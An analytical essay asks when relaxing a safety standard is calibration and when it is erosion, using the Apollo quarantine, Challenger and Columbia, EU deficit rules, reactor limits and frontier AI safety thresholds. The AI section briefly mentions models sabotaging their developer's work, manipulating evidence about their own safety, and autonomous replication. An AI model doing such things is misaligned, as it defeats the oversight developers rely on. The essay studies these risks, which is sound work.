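The National Research Council concluded that the quarantine "would have to be judged a failure", because lethal microbes would have infected both the Pacific and Houston. Degroot, quoted by IFLScience, says it looked like a success "only because it was not needed". Both are surely right about the containment. NASA lowered the protection to keep the astronauts safe, limit equipment weight and meet President Kennedy's 1970 deadline, but none of these reasons made lunar microbes less likely. Protecting the crew from drowning was a serious reason, but the risk to everyone else stayed the same. So although the 1971 decision was calibration, the changes before Apollo 11 were erosion.

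Opening the spacecraft in the ocean also weakened the quarantine in Houston, because it made the barriers there seem pointless to many physical scientists. According to the National Research Council, many of them also thought it obvious that the Moon was sterile, and resented the inconvenience. Many breaches in Houston went unreported. Once staff saw that their managers had given up one important protection, it was harder to persuade them to keep the rest.

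The quarantine's failures made the astronauts' and technicians' good health more informative, because people had touched the dust without falling ill. This is weak evidence, since a handful of people over a few weeks could not reveal a slow disease or harm to ocean life. Their good health also doesn't justify the leaks, because nobody knew beforehand whether the dust would make them ill. The case for ending the quarantine rested on the laboratory tests, which would have been sound even if the barriers had worked.

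### What the cases have in common

In all three cases, somebody investigated the danger directly. The biologists exposed mice to altered bacteria, the FAA counted engine failures, and NASA looked for organisms in lunar soil. None of them relied only on the absence of a disaster. They also kept some oversight when they relaxed the rules, so they had a chance of noticing a mistake.

Aviation regulators could measure more than the biologists could. Engines fail often enough to count, usually without hurting anyone, so regulators could use the failure rate to estimate the risk of a rare disaster. The biologists had no such record and had to use one virus as a stand-in for many possible dangers. AI developers who test how much a model helps with biological weapons are closer to the biologists' position. They can count refusals and wrong answers, but they have no established formula for turning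 those counts into a chance of catastrophe, as the FAA could roughly do with engine shutdown rates.

The agencies' independence varied even more. The FAA did not sell aircraft, but the NIH funded the experiments it regulated, and NASA held nine of the seventeen seats on the first quarantine committee. The NIH's conclusion has held up well, but its critics in 1979 could not have known that it would, and they had to take more on trust than they would have with an outside judge.

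Mistakes would also have been easier to correct in aviation than with the lunar quarantine. The FAA could withdraw an airline's permission after a few alarming engine shutdowns, before anyone died, but reinstating the quarantine would not have brought back an escaped lunar microbe. The FAA's stepwise method is therefore hard to copy where a single failure could be catastrophic.

All three cases were also chosen because they ended well. People who relaxed a rule with disastrous results may have run experiments, kept oversight and moved in steps too, so the features these cases share can't alone explain why they succeeded.

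## Safety rules that wore away

The people in charge of the space shuttle's booster rockets also ran tests, held formal reviews before each flight and moved in small steps. On 28 January 1986 they launched Challenger with a type of seal that hot gas had been damaging for more than four years. The seals in one joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

### From no damage to acceptable damage

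Each booster consisted of stacked steel segments packed with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first, and a layer of putty was supposed to shield them from the burning fuel. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The original standard therefore allowed no damage to them.

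Some NASA engineers disliked the design before the shuttle flew. In 1977 Thiokol pumped water into a motor case at about one and a half times its working pressure, and the metal around the joint bent apart, though calculations had predicted that the joint would close. The gap could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, recommended a redesign and warned in one memo of "catastrophic failure". Thiokol did not think the gap would matter much, and NASA kept the design.

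Damage first appeared on the second flight.

| Flight | Joint temperature | What inspectors found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a first ring | Left it out of the reviews for the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Gas had eroded the first ring in two joints | Accepted that later flights might have some erosion |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Gas had got past the first ring in four joints and heated a second ring | Called the risk acceptable |
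| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | A first ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded its backup | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

NASA changed the standard openly after flight 41-B. Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut out of it had held pressure in a laboratory. NASA treated the difference, about 5 percent, as a safety margin and cleared the next flight. A year later, a ring in a nozzle joint on flight 51-B lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. NASA and Thiokol blamed a leak test that had failed to catch a bad seal, raised the test pressure and kept flying. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, later suggested that if the calculation was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the joints between segments too.

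The leak tests were part of the problem. Higher-pressure air checked the rings more reliably, but it also blew holes in the putty that hot gas could then shoot through. Inspectors found damage between segments on only one of the first nine flights. After NASA raised the test pressure there in early 1984, they found it on more than half of flights. Engineers at both organisations knew about this side effect.

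NASA also relied on a backup it had officially stopped trusting. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had bent, and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The joint no longer met NASA's requirement that such systems survive a single failure, so NASA waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. Two NASA officials said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, though the official who signed it denied this. For the next three years, managers kept citing the second ring as a reason not to worry about damage to the first.

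Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed the launch constraint in July 1985 and waived it himself for each launch. He told the Presidential Commission that a constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". But every flight that landed safely with damaged seals became part of that experience, so the check became easier to pass as the damage got worse. In December, Thiokol engineer Brian Russell wrote a memo asking to close the problem, although nobody had fixed it. He told the commission's chairman that he wrote the memo because he had been asked to.

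### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the overnight temperature in Florida to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −5°C). Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. In Thiokol's tests, a ring squeezed and then released at 100°F kept contact with the metal, but at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far.

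One NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers left the conference call to confer privately, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After half an hour they came back and recommended launching. In testimony quoted by the Presidential Commission, Lund described how the burden of proof had moved. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening its staff tried to prove that the motor would fail and, in Lund's words, "were unable to do that".

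The engineers could have made a better case with data they already had. During the call, someone objected that cold could not be the explanation because a flight at 75°F had also left soot behind a ring. The managers were comparing only the flights with damage, which had occurred at a wide range of temperatures, when they should have included the flights without damage too. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage between segments, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

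The air had warmed to 36°F by liftoff, but the joint was at about 31°F. Challenger broke up 73 seconds later.

### A safety factor of three

NASA argued that the damage was tolerable. The erosion on flight 51-C was a third of the ring's radius deep, and tests suggested that a ring would not fail until a cut was a full radius deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected that this misused the term. Engineers who build a bridge with a safety factor of three make it strong enough for three times the expected load, in case a lorry is overweight or the steel has a hidden flaw. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The crack means the engineers have misunderstood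 something, so they can't assume the next crack will stop at the same depth.

NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but Feynman found that it was a curve fitted to scattered data. Some points were twice as high as the curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. He also found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

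Feynman noticed a similar loosening of the rules for the shuttle's main engines. NASA first allowed an engine to fly for only half as long as two test engines had run without failing. When some turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that the limit, which removed the factor of two. It then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke, so by definition no engine had failed. In Feynman's account, the FAA, whose rules for twin-engine airliners worked well, counted a cracked blade as a failure. It also counted every engine that stopped in flight, even if the aircraft landed safely. If NASA had counted each eroded ring as a failure too, by 1985 it would have had many to learn from without losing anyone.

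### Drift without rule-breaking

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concludes that the Challenger launch was a mistake made by people who were following the rules. She had expected to find in the archives that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, a profile published forty years after the accident, recounts how the documents changed her mind.

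She calls the process that led to it the normalisation of deviance. When a ring came back damaged, engineers first treated the damage as a sign of increased risk. They analysed it, found a cause that seemed peculiar to that flight, corrected it and declared the remaining risk acceptable. The next time, they compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. No single step was large enough to alarm them. Following every procedure also reassured them, because engineers associated rules with safety.

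Senior managers could have noticed the trend, but they depended on the engineers' summaries. In February 1985 an 18-page analysis of the seals mentioned the effect of cold, but the one-page version that reached the top-level review did not mention temperature. Vaughan thinks any large organisation loses information this way, without anyone deciding to hide it.

Vaughan's claim that nobody broke a rule seems too strong. The Presidential Commission found that Marshall never told the next level of management about the launch constraint, although NASA's reporting rules required it to. Vaughan also writes that most launches had no booster problems, so the warnings looked weak and mixed. That fits the early years, but the Commission's records show damage or heating of seals on eight of the nine flights in 1985. By then some engineers were frightened. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in July of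 a catastrophe if the company did not act, and in October a colleague began a report with the word "HELP!"

The central idea holds despite these objections, because it doesn't assume everyone was innocent. It explains how an organisation can abandon a standard without ever deciding to. In the terms used earlier, NASA treated "no damage" as a cognitive expectation and revised it whenever events contradicted it. Its staff believed they were adjusting the standard to the evidence, but that evidence was mostly that the previous shuttle had come back. They never established why the seals burned more on some flights than on others.

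### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. During its launch two weeks earlier, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and hit the left wing, and the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on most flights, and that managers had come to see the damage as a maintenance issue to handle between missions.

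In October 2002 a large chunk of foam broke off the tank and dented one of the boosters. NASA had recorded every earlier known loss from that part of the tank as an anomaly to be resolved before the next launch. It did not record this one as an anomaly, and it let the deadline for an explanation slip until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's last. Managers approved the first of those flights after seeing a slide that put the probability of losing foam at "no higher/no lower" than on previous flights, which, as the Board pointed out, meant it was just as high as before. A safety office put the chance of avoiding another loss at 99 percent, but the Board found that foam had come off that area on about one flight in ten.

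The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA's record of experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to fit each larger anomaly. It disagreed with Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette, because a person playing that game knows the next shot may kill him, and NASA's managers did not think they were taking such a risk. The Board's findings support Vaughan's theory less than they seem to, because she wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history. The record of the foam losses, however, doesn't depend on her interpretation.

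### The European deficit limit

Unlike NASA's managers, who thought they were keeping to their rules, France and Germany knowingly broke theirs. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set the terms for the euro, limited a government's annual deficit to 3 percent of national output and its total debt to 60 percent. Germany feared that other countries would borrow recklessly once they shared a currency with it, so it pressed for the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which added deadlines and fines of up to 0.5 percent of output.

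The two limits are consistent if economies grow by about 5 percent a year, including inflation. A country whose debt is 60 percent of output can then borrow 3 percent of output each year, which increases its debt by 5 percent, and the ratio of debt to output stays the same.

Both countries exceeded the deficit limit in 2002, and by more in 2003. The Council of member states' finance ministers had told them to get back under it by 2004. In the autumn of 2003 the European Commission, which monitors compliance, judged that they were not doing enough. It proposed giving them an extra year but putting them under closer supervision, the last stage before fines. On 25 November the proposals failed to get enough votes. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. The ministers instead put both procedures on hold and accepted the two governments' promises to do better.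 Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain objected. Portugal, a much smaller country, had already made painful cuts after breaching the limit in 2001.

The European Commission sued the Council, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled that the ministers could vote the proposals down, but could not suspend the procedure or rewrite their earlier demands in a way the rules did not provide for. The court upheld the norm in Luhmann's sense, since it declared the ministers' departure from the procedure unlawful and left the limit in force. But it could not make them vote for sanctions, and neither country ever paid a fine.

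In 2005 the governments changed the rules by the proper procedure. They kept the 3 percent limit but made it easier to excuse a breach. Before then, a country was sure of an exemption only if its output fell by at least 2 percent in a year. Under the new rules, any fall could count, as could a long period of very slow growth. Governments could also cite "other relevant factors" and get more time to correct a deficit.

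Many economists thought the old pact needed changing, for better reasons than the convenience of France and Germany. Tax receipts fall in a recession, so a rigid deficit limit forces governments to cut spending just when cuts do most harm, and it does nothing to make them save in good years. Romano Prodi, an economist and the European Commission's president, had called the pact "stupid" in 2002. Roel Beetsma and Xavier Debrun argued in 2005 that an enforcer with some discretion could restrain deficits without discouraging reforms that cost money at first and bring benefits later, but only if outsiders could see what governments were really doing with their budgets. The reform also made the rules stricter in one way, by setting each country a long-term target adjusted for the business cycle and asking for steady progress towards it. The European Central Bank was nevertheless "seriously concerned"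 that the changes would weaken confidence in the rules.

The reform looks like a mixture of calibration and erosion. Economists had made the argument about recessions before the breaches, and others could check its claim about how economies work. But European economies were growing by less than 5 percent a year. With growth of 3 percent, a country that always runs a 3 percent deficit ends up with debt of about 100 percent of output. Protecting the debt limit would therefore have required a lower limit on deficits in normal years. The new targets addressed this only partly, since no fines backed them. The governments used the evidence for leniency more readily than the evidence for strictness, and two of those that gained most had votes on the result.

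The later evidence is inconclusive. Germany got its deficit below 3 percent in 2006, so the leniency did not lead to runaway borrowing there. In the debt crisis that began in 2009, Greece turned out to have misreported its deficits, while Ireland and Spain got into trouble after years of obeying the limit. In 2011 the EU fixed the weakness that France and Germany had exploited in 2003. Fines would now take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against them.

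### Ageing reactors

American regulators may have let their safety limits on old nuclear reactors wear away, but this case is less clear. In June 2011 an Associated Press investigation concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had repeatedly loosened safety limits as plants came close to exceeding them. The NRC allowed more leakage when valves leaked, in some cases up to 20 times the original limit, and approved an easier test when tubes cracked. The NRC replied that the original limits had been needlessly strict, because the engineers who set them had known less and so had added large margins.

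The most serious dispute concerned the steel vessel that holds the reactor's core. Neutrons from the fuel gradually make the steel brittle. In an emergency, operators may have to flood a hot vessel with cold water while it is still under pressure, and a small flaw in brittle steel could then grow into a crack right through the wall. Engineers track the danger with a reference temperature, roughly the point below which the steel becomes brittle. It rises as the vessel ages, and the NRC limits how high it may go. The Associated Press reported that the NRC had raised this limit to 50 percent and then 78 percent above the original, from 200°F to as much as 356°F. (The percentages mean little, since in Celsius the second figure would be 93 percent.)

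Unlike NASA, the NRC based its highest limits on a risk estimate. It introduced these limits in 2010 as an option for plants that carried out extra inspections, and set them so that the estimated chance of a crack through the vessel wall was no more than one in a million per reactor per year. Its guidance for the older rule had accepted five in a million. On paper, the NRC therefore allowed more brittle steel while accepting less risk, much as the FAA had allowed longer flights with more reliable engines. This depends on the estimate being right, and Feynman's complaint about models fitted to scattered data could apply here too.

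The absence of accidents isn't enough to settle the question. By 2011, American reactors of the relevant type had run for roughly 2,000 combined years without a vessel breaking. Even if the true risk were one in 10,000 per reactor per year, a hundred times the NRC's target, the chance of no vessel breaking in that time would be about 82 percent.

Direct measurements would be more informative. Plants keep samples of their vessel steel inside the reactor, nearer the fuel than the wall is, so that the samples turn brittle sooner. Engineers remove them every few years and break them. If the samples regularly turned out more brittle than the NRC's formula predicted, the new limit would be too loose, however carefully the NRC had derived it. Researchers have also counted the flaws in steel cut from the vessels of plants that never operated. Larger or more numerous flaws than the NRC's model assumes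 would weaken its claim that the old limit was too strict, and smaller ones would support it.

The NRC's files could show whether it was calibrating in good faith, including whether officials chose the one-in-a-million target before they knew which plants would pass, and whether any plant has ever lost its permission to run because of bad results. There is some evidence on both sides. The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts shut down in 1991 because of doubts about its vessel, and never reopened. But in 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay an inspection by several weeks, and when workers looked, they found that acid had eaten through the steel of the vessel's lid down to a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

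Davis-Besse makes the charge of commercial pressure believable, but it doesn't show that the limit on brittleness is wrong. The valves and tubes also have to be assessed separately. Even if a valve leaks 20 times as much as the old limit allowed, the public's radiation dose in an accident might stay below the legal maximum. Outside engineers could check this by repeating the calculation with pessimistic assumptions. If the dose stayed below the maximum only with optimistic assumptions, the Associated Press would be right about the valves even if the NRC was right about the vessels.

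## When a capability threshold moves

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI that automates AI research five times since 2023, as AI has moved closer to that capability. In November 2026 the company announced that it had met the latest version, largely because of what it expected from future models.

The worry behind every version is that AI systems will do more and more of the research that produces their successors. Each generation might then arrive sooner than the one before, which is called recursive self-improvement. A company could find that its models help with weapons or cyberattacks before it has protections ready. People disagree about how near this is. In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues report that some observers saw AI companies' use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software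 tools.

### From replication to research

Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for any model that reached a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly the ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", where it would only test the model further and prepare safeguards faster. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer believed the abilities it had described called for the stricter safeguards. It added its first threshold for research in the same revision.

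That reason concerns the danger, as calibration requires, and no model had yet reached the old limit. But it is a statement of belief, with no study that others could check. A critical note from 2024, *My reading of Anthropic's ARA threshold, which nobody has yet contradicted*, also accused the company of treating the limit as only a warning line while the old policy was still in force. The critic accepted that the limit may have been too low, but thought the company should "raise it officially". A company that thinks a limit is too strict should keep enforcing it until it has officially changed it.

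In March 2025, Anthropic split the research threshold into two levels. The lower level covered models that could do a junior researcher's job, and the upper level covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. In February 2026, Anthropic struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the lower level. The model was by then too capable for the tests to measure, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

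METR (2026) listed the survey's problems in a summary published in May. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

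Later in February, in version 3.0, Anthropic replaced both levels with a single threshold, which a model would meet if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This is close to the old upper level. Anthropic dropped the lower level, which it had just found hard to rule out.

The public lost less protection than this suggests. Because of its weapons threshold, Anthropic already had the tighter security that the lower level required. The level also required a written argument about misaligned goals, but Anthropic had promised to report on sabotage risk for its most capable new models anyway. In version 3.0, it committed to reporting on these risks for any model that could plausibly sabotage Anthropic's work. It expected to be able to argue that the risks were under control, but no longer guaranteed that it could.

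Anthropic's policy did lose an early warning. In version 3.0, Anthropic conceded that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. It repeated the concession in the July version but added no such thresholds.

### What counts as doubling

Readers soon noticed that the February wording could mean either that AI as a whole was advancing twice as fast or only that researchers were twice as productive. In April, Anthropic said it meant the former.

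This choice matters because research also needs computing power, which doesn't double when researchers work faster. In a July note, METR (2026) guesses that researchers would need to become about 3.5 times as productive before overall progress doubled. Productivity is also hard to measure. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But METR suggests in the same note that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function, and that people may now have it write low-stakes code worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code.

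Doubling the rate of progress takes more than it may seem. In a footnote, Anthropic imagines a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold gain:

3 × 3 = 9

Progress at double the rate would fit two such years into one. The second year's gain multiplies the first, so the result is 81 times, not 18:

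9 × 9 = 81

A gain of 18 times in a year would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

The April version compared actual progress with the progress Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing much to research. In July the company added a requirement that progress also be double the fastest rate it has seen without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

Suppose progress used to be ninefold a year, but researchers have used up the easy ideas and would now manage only threefold a year without AI. AI brings the pace back to ninefold. This is a doubling under the April comparison, because two years of the slower progress now happen in one (3 × 3 = 9), but not under the July comparison, because AI is only advancing as fast as it did before. A doubling under the July comparison would require 81-fold progress a year (9 × 9 = 81).

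| Yearly progress without AI's help | Actual yearly progress | Double the rate without AI (April)? | Also double the past rate of 9 times (July)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 81 times | Yes | Yes |
| 3 times | 9 times | Yes | No |
| 3 times | 27 times | Yes | No |

Anthropic said it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, there may be good reason to expect progress to continue at the same speed. This is a sensible explanation of the second row.

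It doesn't explain the third row, where AI has tripled the rate researchers would have managed alone. Progress there is 50 percent faster than it has ever been (9 × 3 = 27, or a year and a half of progress at the old rate). AI is accelerating progress, yet the threshold isn't met. Anthropic might reply that a 50 percent acceleration is too small to be called dramatic, but its published reason covers only progress that is constant or slowing.

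The July version also depends on how the company explains its past progress. Suppose annual progress rose from 9-fold to 27-fold and stayed there for three generations of models. If AI caused the rise, the rate to double is still 9, and the threshold is 9 × 9, or 81. If better management or more computing power caused it, the rate to double becomes 27, and the threshold is 27 × 27, or 729. A company that attributes an acceleration to something other than AI therefore makes its threshold much harder to meet.

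### Met by forecast

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering its models as of 15 July. The company concluded that the threshold had not been met, but SiliconANGLE reported that it was less confident of this than before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025.

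METR, which also read the private version, thought the public one understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private text was a factor just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

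The criticism seems fair. "Less than 2" describes both 1.97 and 1.1, but a reader would draw very different conclusions from the two numbers. In the policy's example, 1.97 times the normal rate would mean a yearly gain of about 76 times, when the threshold requires 81. No one can measure progress precisely enough to tell the two apart.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

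METR published that review on 5 November alongside a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on the broader study with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. The study's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

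If that interval is read as a probability distribution around 1.9, there is roughly a 40 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. Even this may be too precise, because other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

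METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. That would easily meet the threshold's causal requirement, which is only that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. But the benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, so the results may not carry over to messier work.

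Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redacted information could help other developers go faster. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a lighter METR review from October that covers another part of the August report. It discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though the company redacted nothing.

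Some readers thought METR's evidence was already enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally, and had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts.

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors about its risks. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant passage in its prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and added that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than on what its current models had shown.

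A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Since April, the policy has let Anthropic count either observed or expected progress.

Forecasts are useful because benchmark scores show how fast a company was improving its models some months ago, and a company that waits for them may respond too late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not discuss the company's forecasts for future models because of the redactions.

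### What Anthropic now has to do

Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to carry out a list of plans, some of which it had already begun. Anthropic does not have to stop training or delay a release, because in February it made such promises depend on competitors.

Anthropic has to carry out a set of ambitious security research projects, which it had launched by April. It also has to keep records of all its critical AI development and use AI systems to search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or by the AI systems themselves. It has to assess its models' alignment systematically, and become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It also has to report on its progress and submit the reports to outside review.

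The July policy also says that a developer at this point should be able to show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that using or stealing them would not make even a team backed by a leading state much more likely to cause one. However, these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Even some of the firm duties may not apply yet. At a minimum, the policy requires a full outside review of models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold, and in November it named no such model. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

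Anthropic deserves less credit for its announcement because it could admit to meeting this threshold without holding back any product. It could have gone on disputing the numbers, but choosing not to doesn't prove good faith. If the admission had required a pause, the company would have had a much stronger reason to trust its lowest estimates. It also had legal reasons to warn investors of anything that might later surprise them.

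### Learning or giving way

The April revision looks mostly like calibration. Readers had found a real ambiguity, and Anthropic resolved it within six weeks. It chose the reading that made the threshold harder to meet, but this was also the more natural reading, since the February text referred to "AI progress" and didn't mention researchers.

The case for the July revision is that Anthropic came to understand better why it had set the threshold. It had worried about runaway progress, then noticed that its wording would also cover AI that only kept progress steady. The company explained the change publicly and announced four months later that it had met even the harder threshold, so if the revision was an attempt to avoid the threshold, it worked only briefly.

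But an additional condition can only make a threshold harder to meet. The July text also requires that the trend "seems likely to" lead to greater acceleration, where the April text required only that it "could". The timing is awkward because the revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date by which, according to METR, Anthropic's models may already have crossed the threshold. People inside the company, unlike outsiders, could have known that the figure was getting close to two.

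The revision also addresses only one of the dangers. If AI systems do most of a company's research, people may lose track of how the next model works, even if progress is no faster than before. In the example where AI restores progress from 3 to 9 times a year, AI contributes a great deal, so people may understand less of the work. Anthropic recognises this danger, since it advises developers at this threshold to consider that AI systems may have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Its separate threshold for sabotage covers part of the problem.

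On balance, the July revision seems to be calibration that went further than its stated reason. Anthropic's explanation covers only the exclusion of cases where progress is constant or slowing. The revision requires a full doubling of the past rate, so it also excludes cases like the one in the third row of the table, and Anthropic gave no evidence that these are safe.

The February revision is harder to defend. Anthropic dropped the lower level after finding that it could not confidently rule out that its models had reached it, but a danger is no smaller for being hard to measure. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they treated unexplained damage to the shuttle's seals as acceptable. Anthropic did more than they did, because it still wrote the sabotage reports, but it could have kept the lower level as a warning point and reported that its models might have passed it.

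### Biological weapons and persuasion

Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and it is hard to tell whether the new threshold is higher or lower. Before May 2026, it applied to models that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. It now applies to models that can replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design such a weapon.

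| | April 2026 | After the May revision |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| What the model does | Gives significant help | Replaces a world-leading specialist from design to deployment |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |

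The lower level of harm makes the new threshold easier to meet, but requiring the model to replace a specialist, rather than just give useful help, makes it harder. A model that could replace a specialist in designing a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would meet the new threshold but not the old one. A model that gave useful help with something far worse, but couldn't do the whole task, would have met only the old one. To classify the revision as a loosening or a tightening, someone would have to judge how likely each kind of model is.

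Anthropic said only that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". It may well do so. If a shortage of experts is the main obstacle to such weapons, it makes sense to ask whether a model can replace them, and the old wording, "significantly help", was vague. The company also left the protections at this threshold as they were, so it was not cutting costs there. But it published no reason to think that partial help with the worst weapons had become less dangerous. It could have kept the old wording as a second way to meet the threshold.

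Companies can also add or remove a category of danger. OpenAI's 2023 framework covered persuasion, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and models' ability to act autonomously. It had rated some of its models "medium" for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked their release. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category, saying it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

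The two companies had access to much the same published research, so evidence alone is unlikely to explain why they moved in opposite directions. OpenAI had limited its framework to dangers that met several conditions, including that the harm is severe and either too sudden or too lasting to put right afterwards. Because that decision was about the framework's purpose, OpenAI could share all of Google DeepMind's beliefs about manipulative AI and still deal with it elsewhere.

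Moving a danger to another set of rules keeps the same level of protection only if those rules are as strong. A restriction on campaigning can stop a political consultant from using a model, but it does not prevent the release of a dangerously persuasive model, which the old framework could have done. OpenAI therefore gave up a possible reason to withhold a model without showing that persuasion was less dangerous than it had thought. Google DeepMind's new threshold at least gives the company such a reason, though the word "substantially" leaves it plenty of room to decide that no model has reached the threshold.

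### If nobody can measure it

For a norm to work, people must be able to recognise when someone has broken it. A host who asks his guests to leave before it gets too late may sincerely want them to go, but he can hardly call them rude for staying until eleven when he hasn't told them what counts as too late. A company that can't tell whether its models have met a capability threshold has a similar problem.

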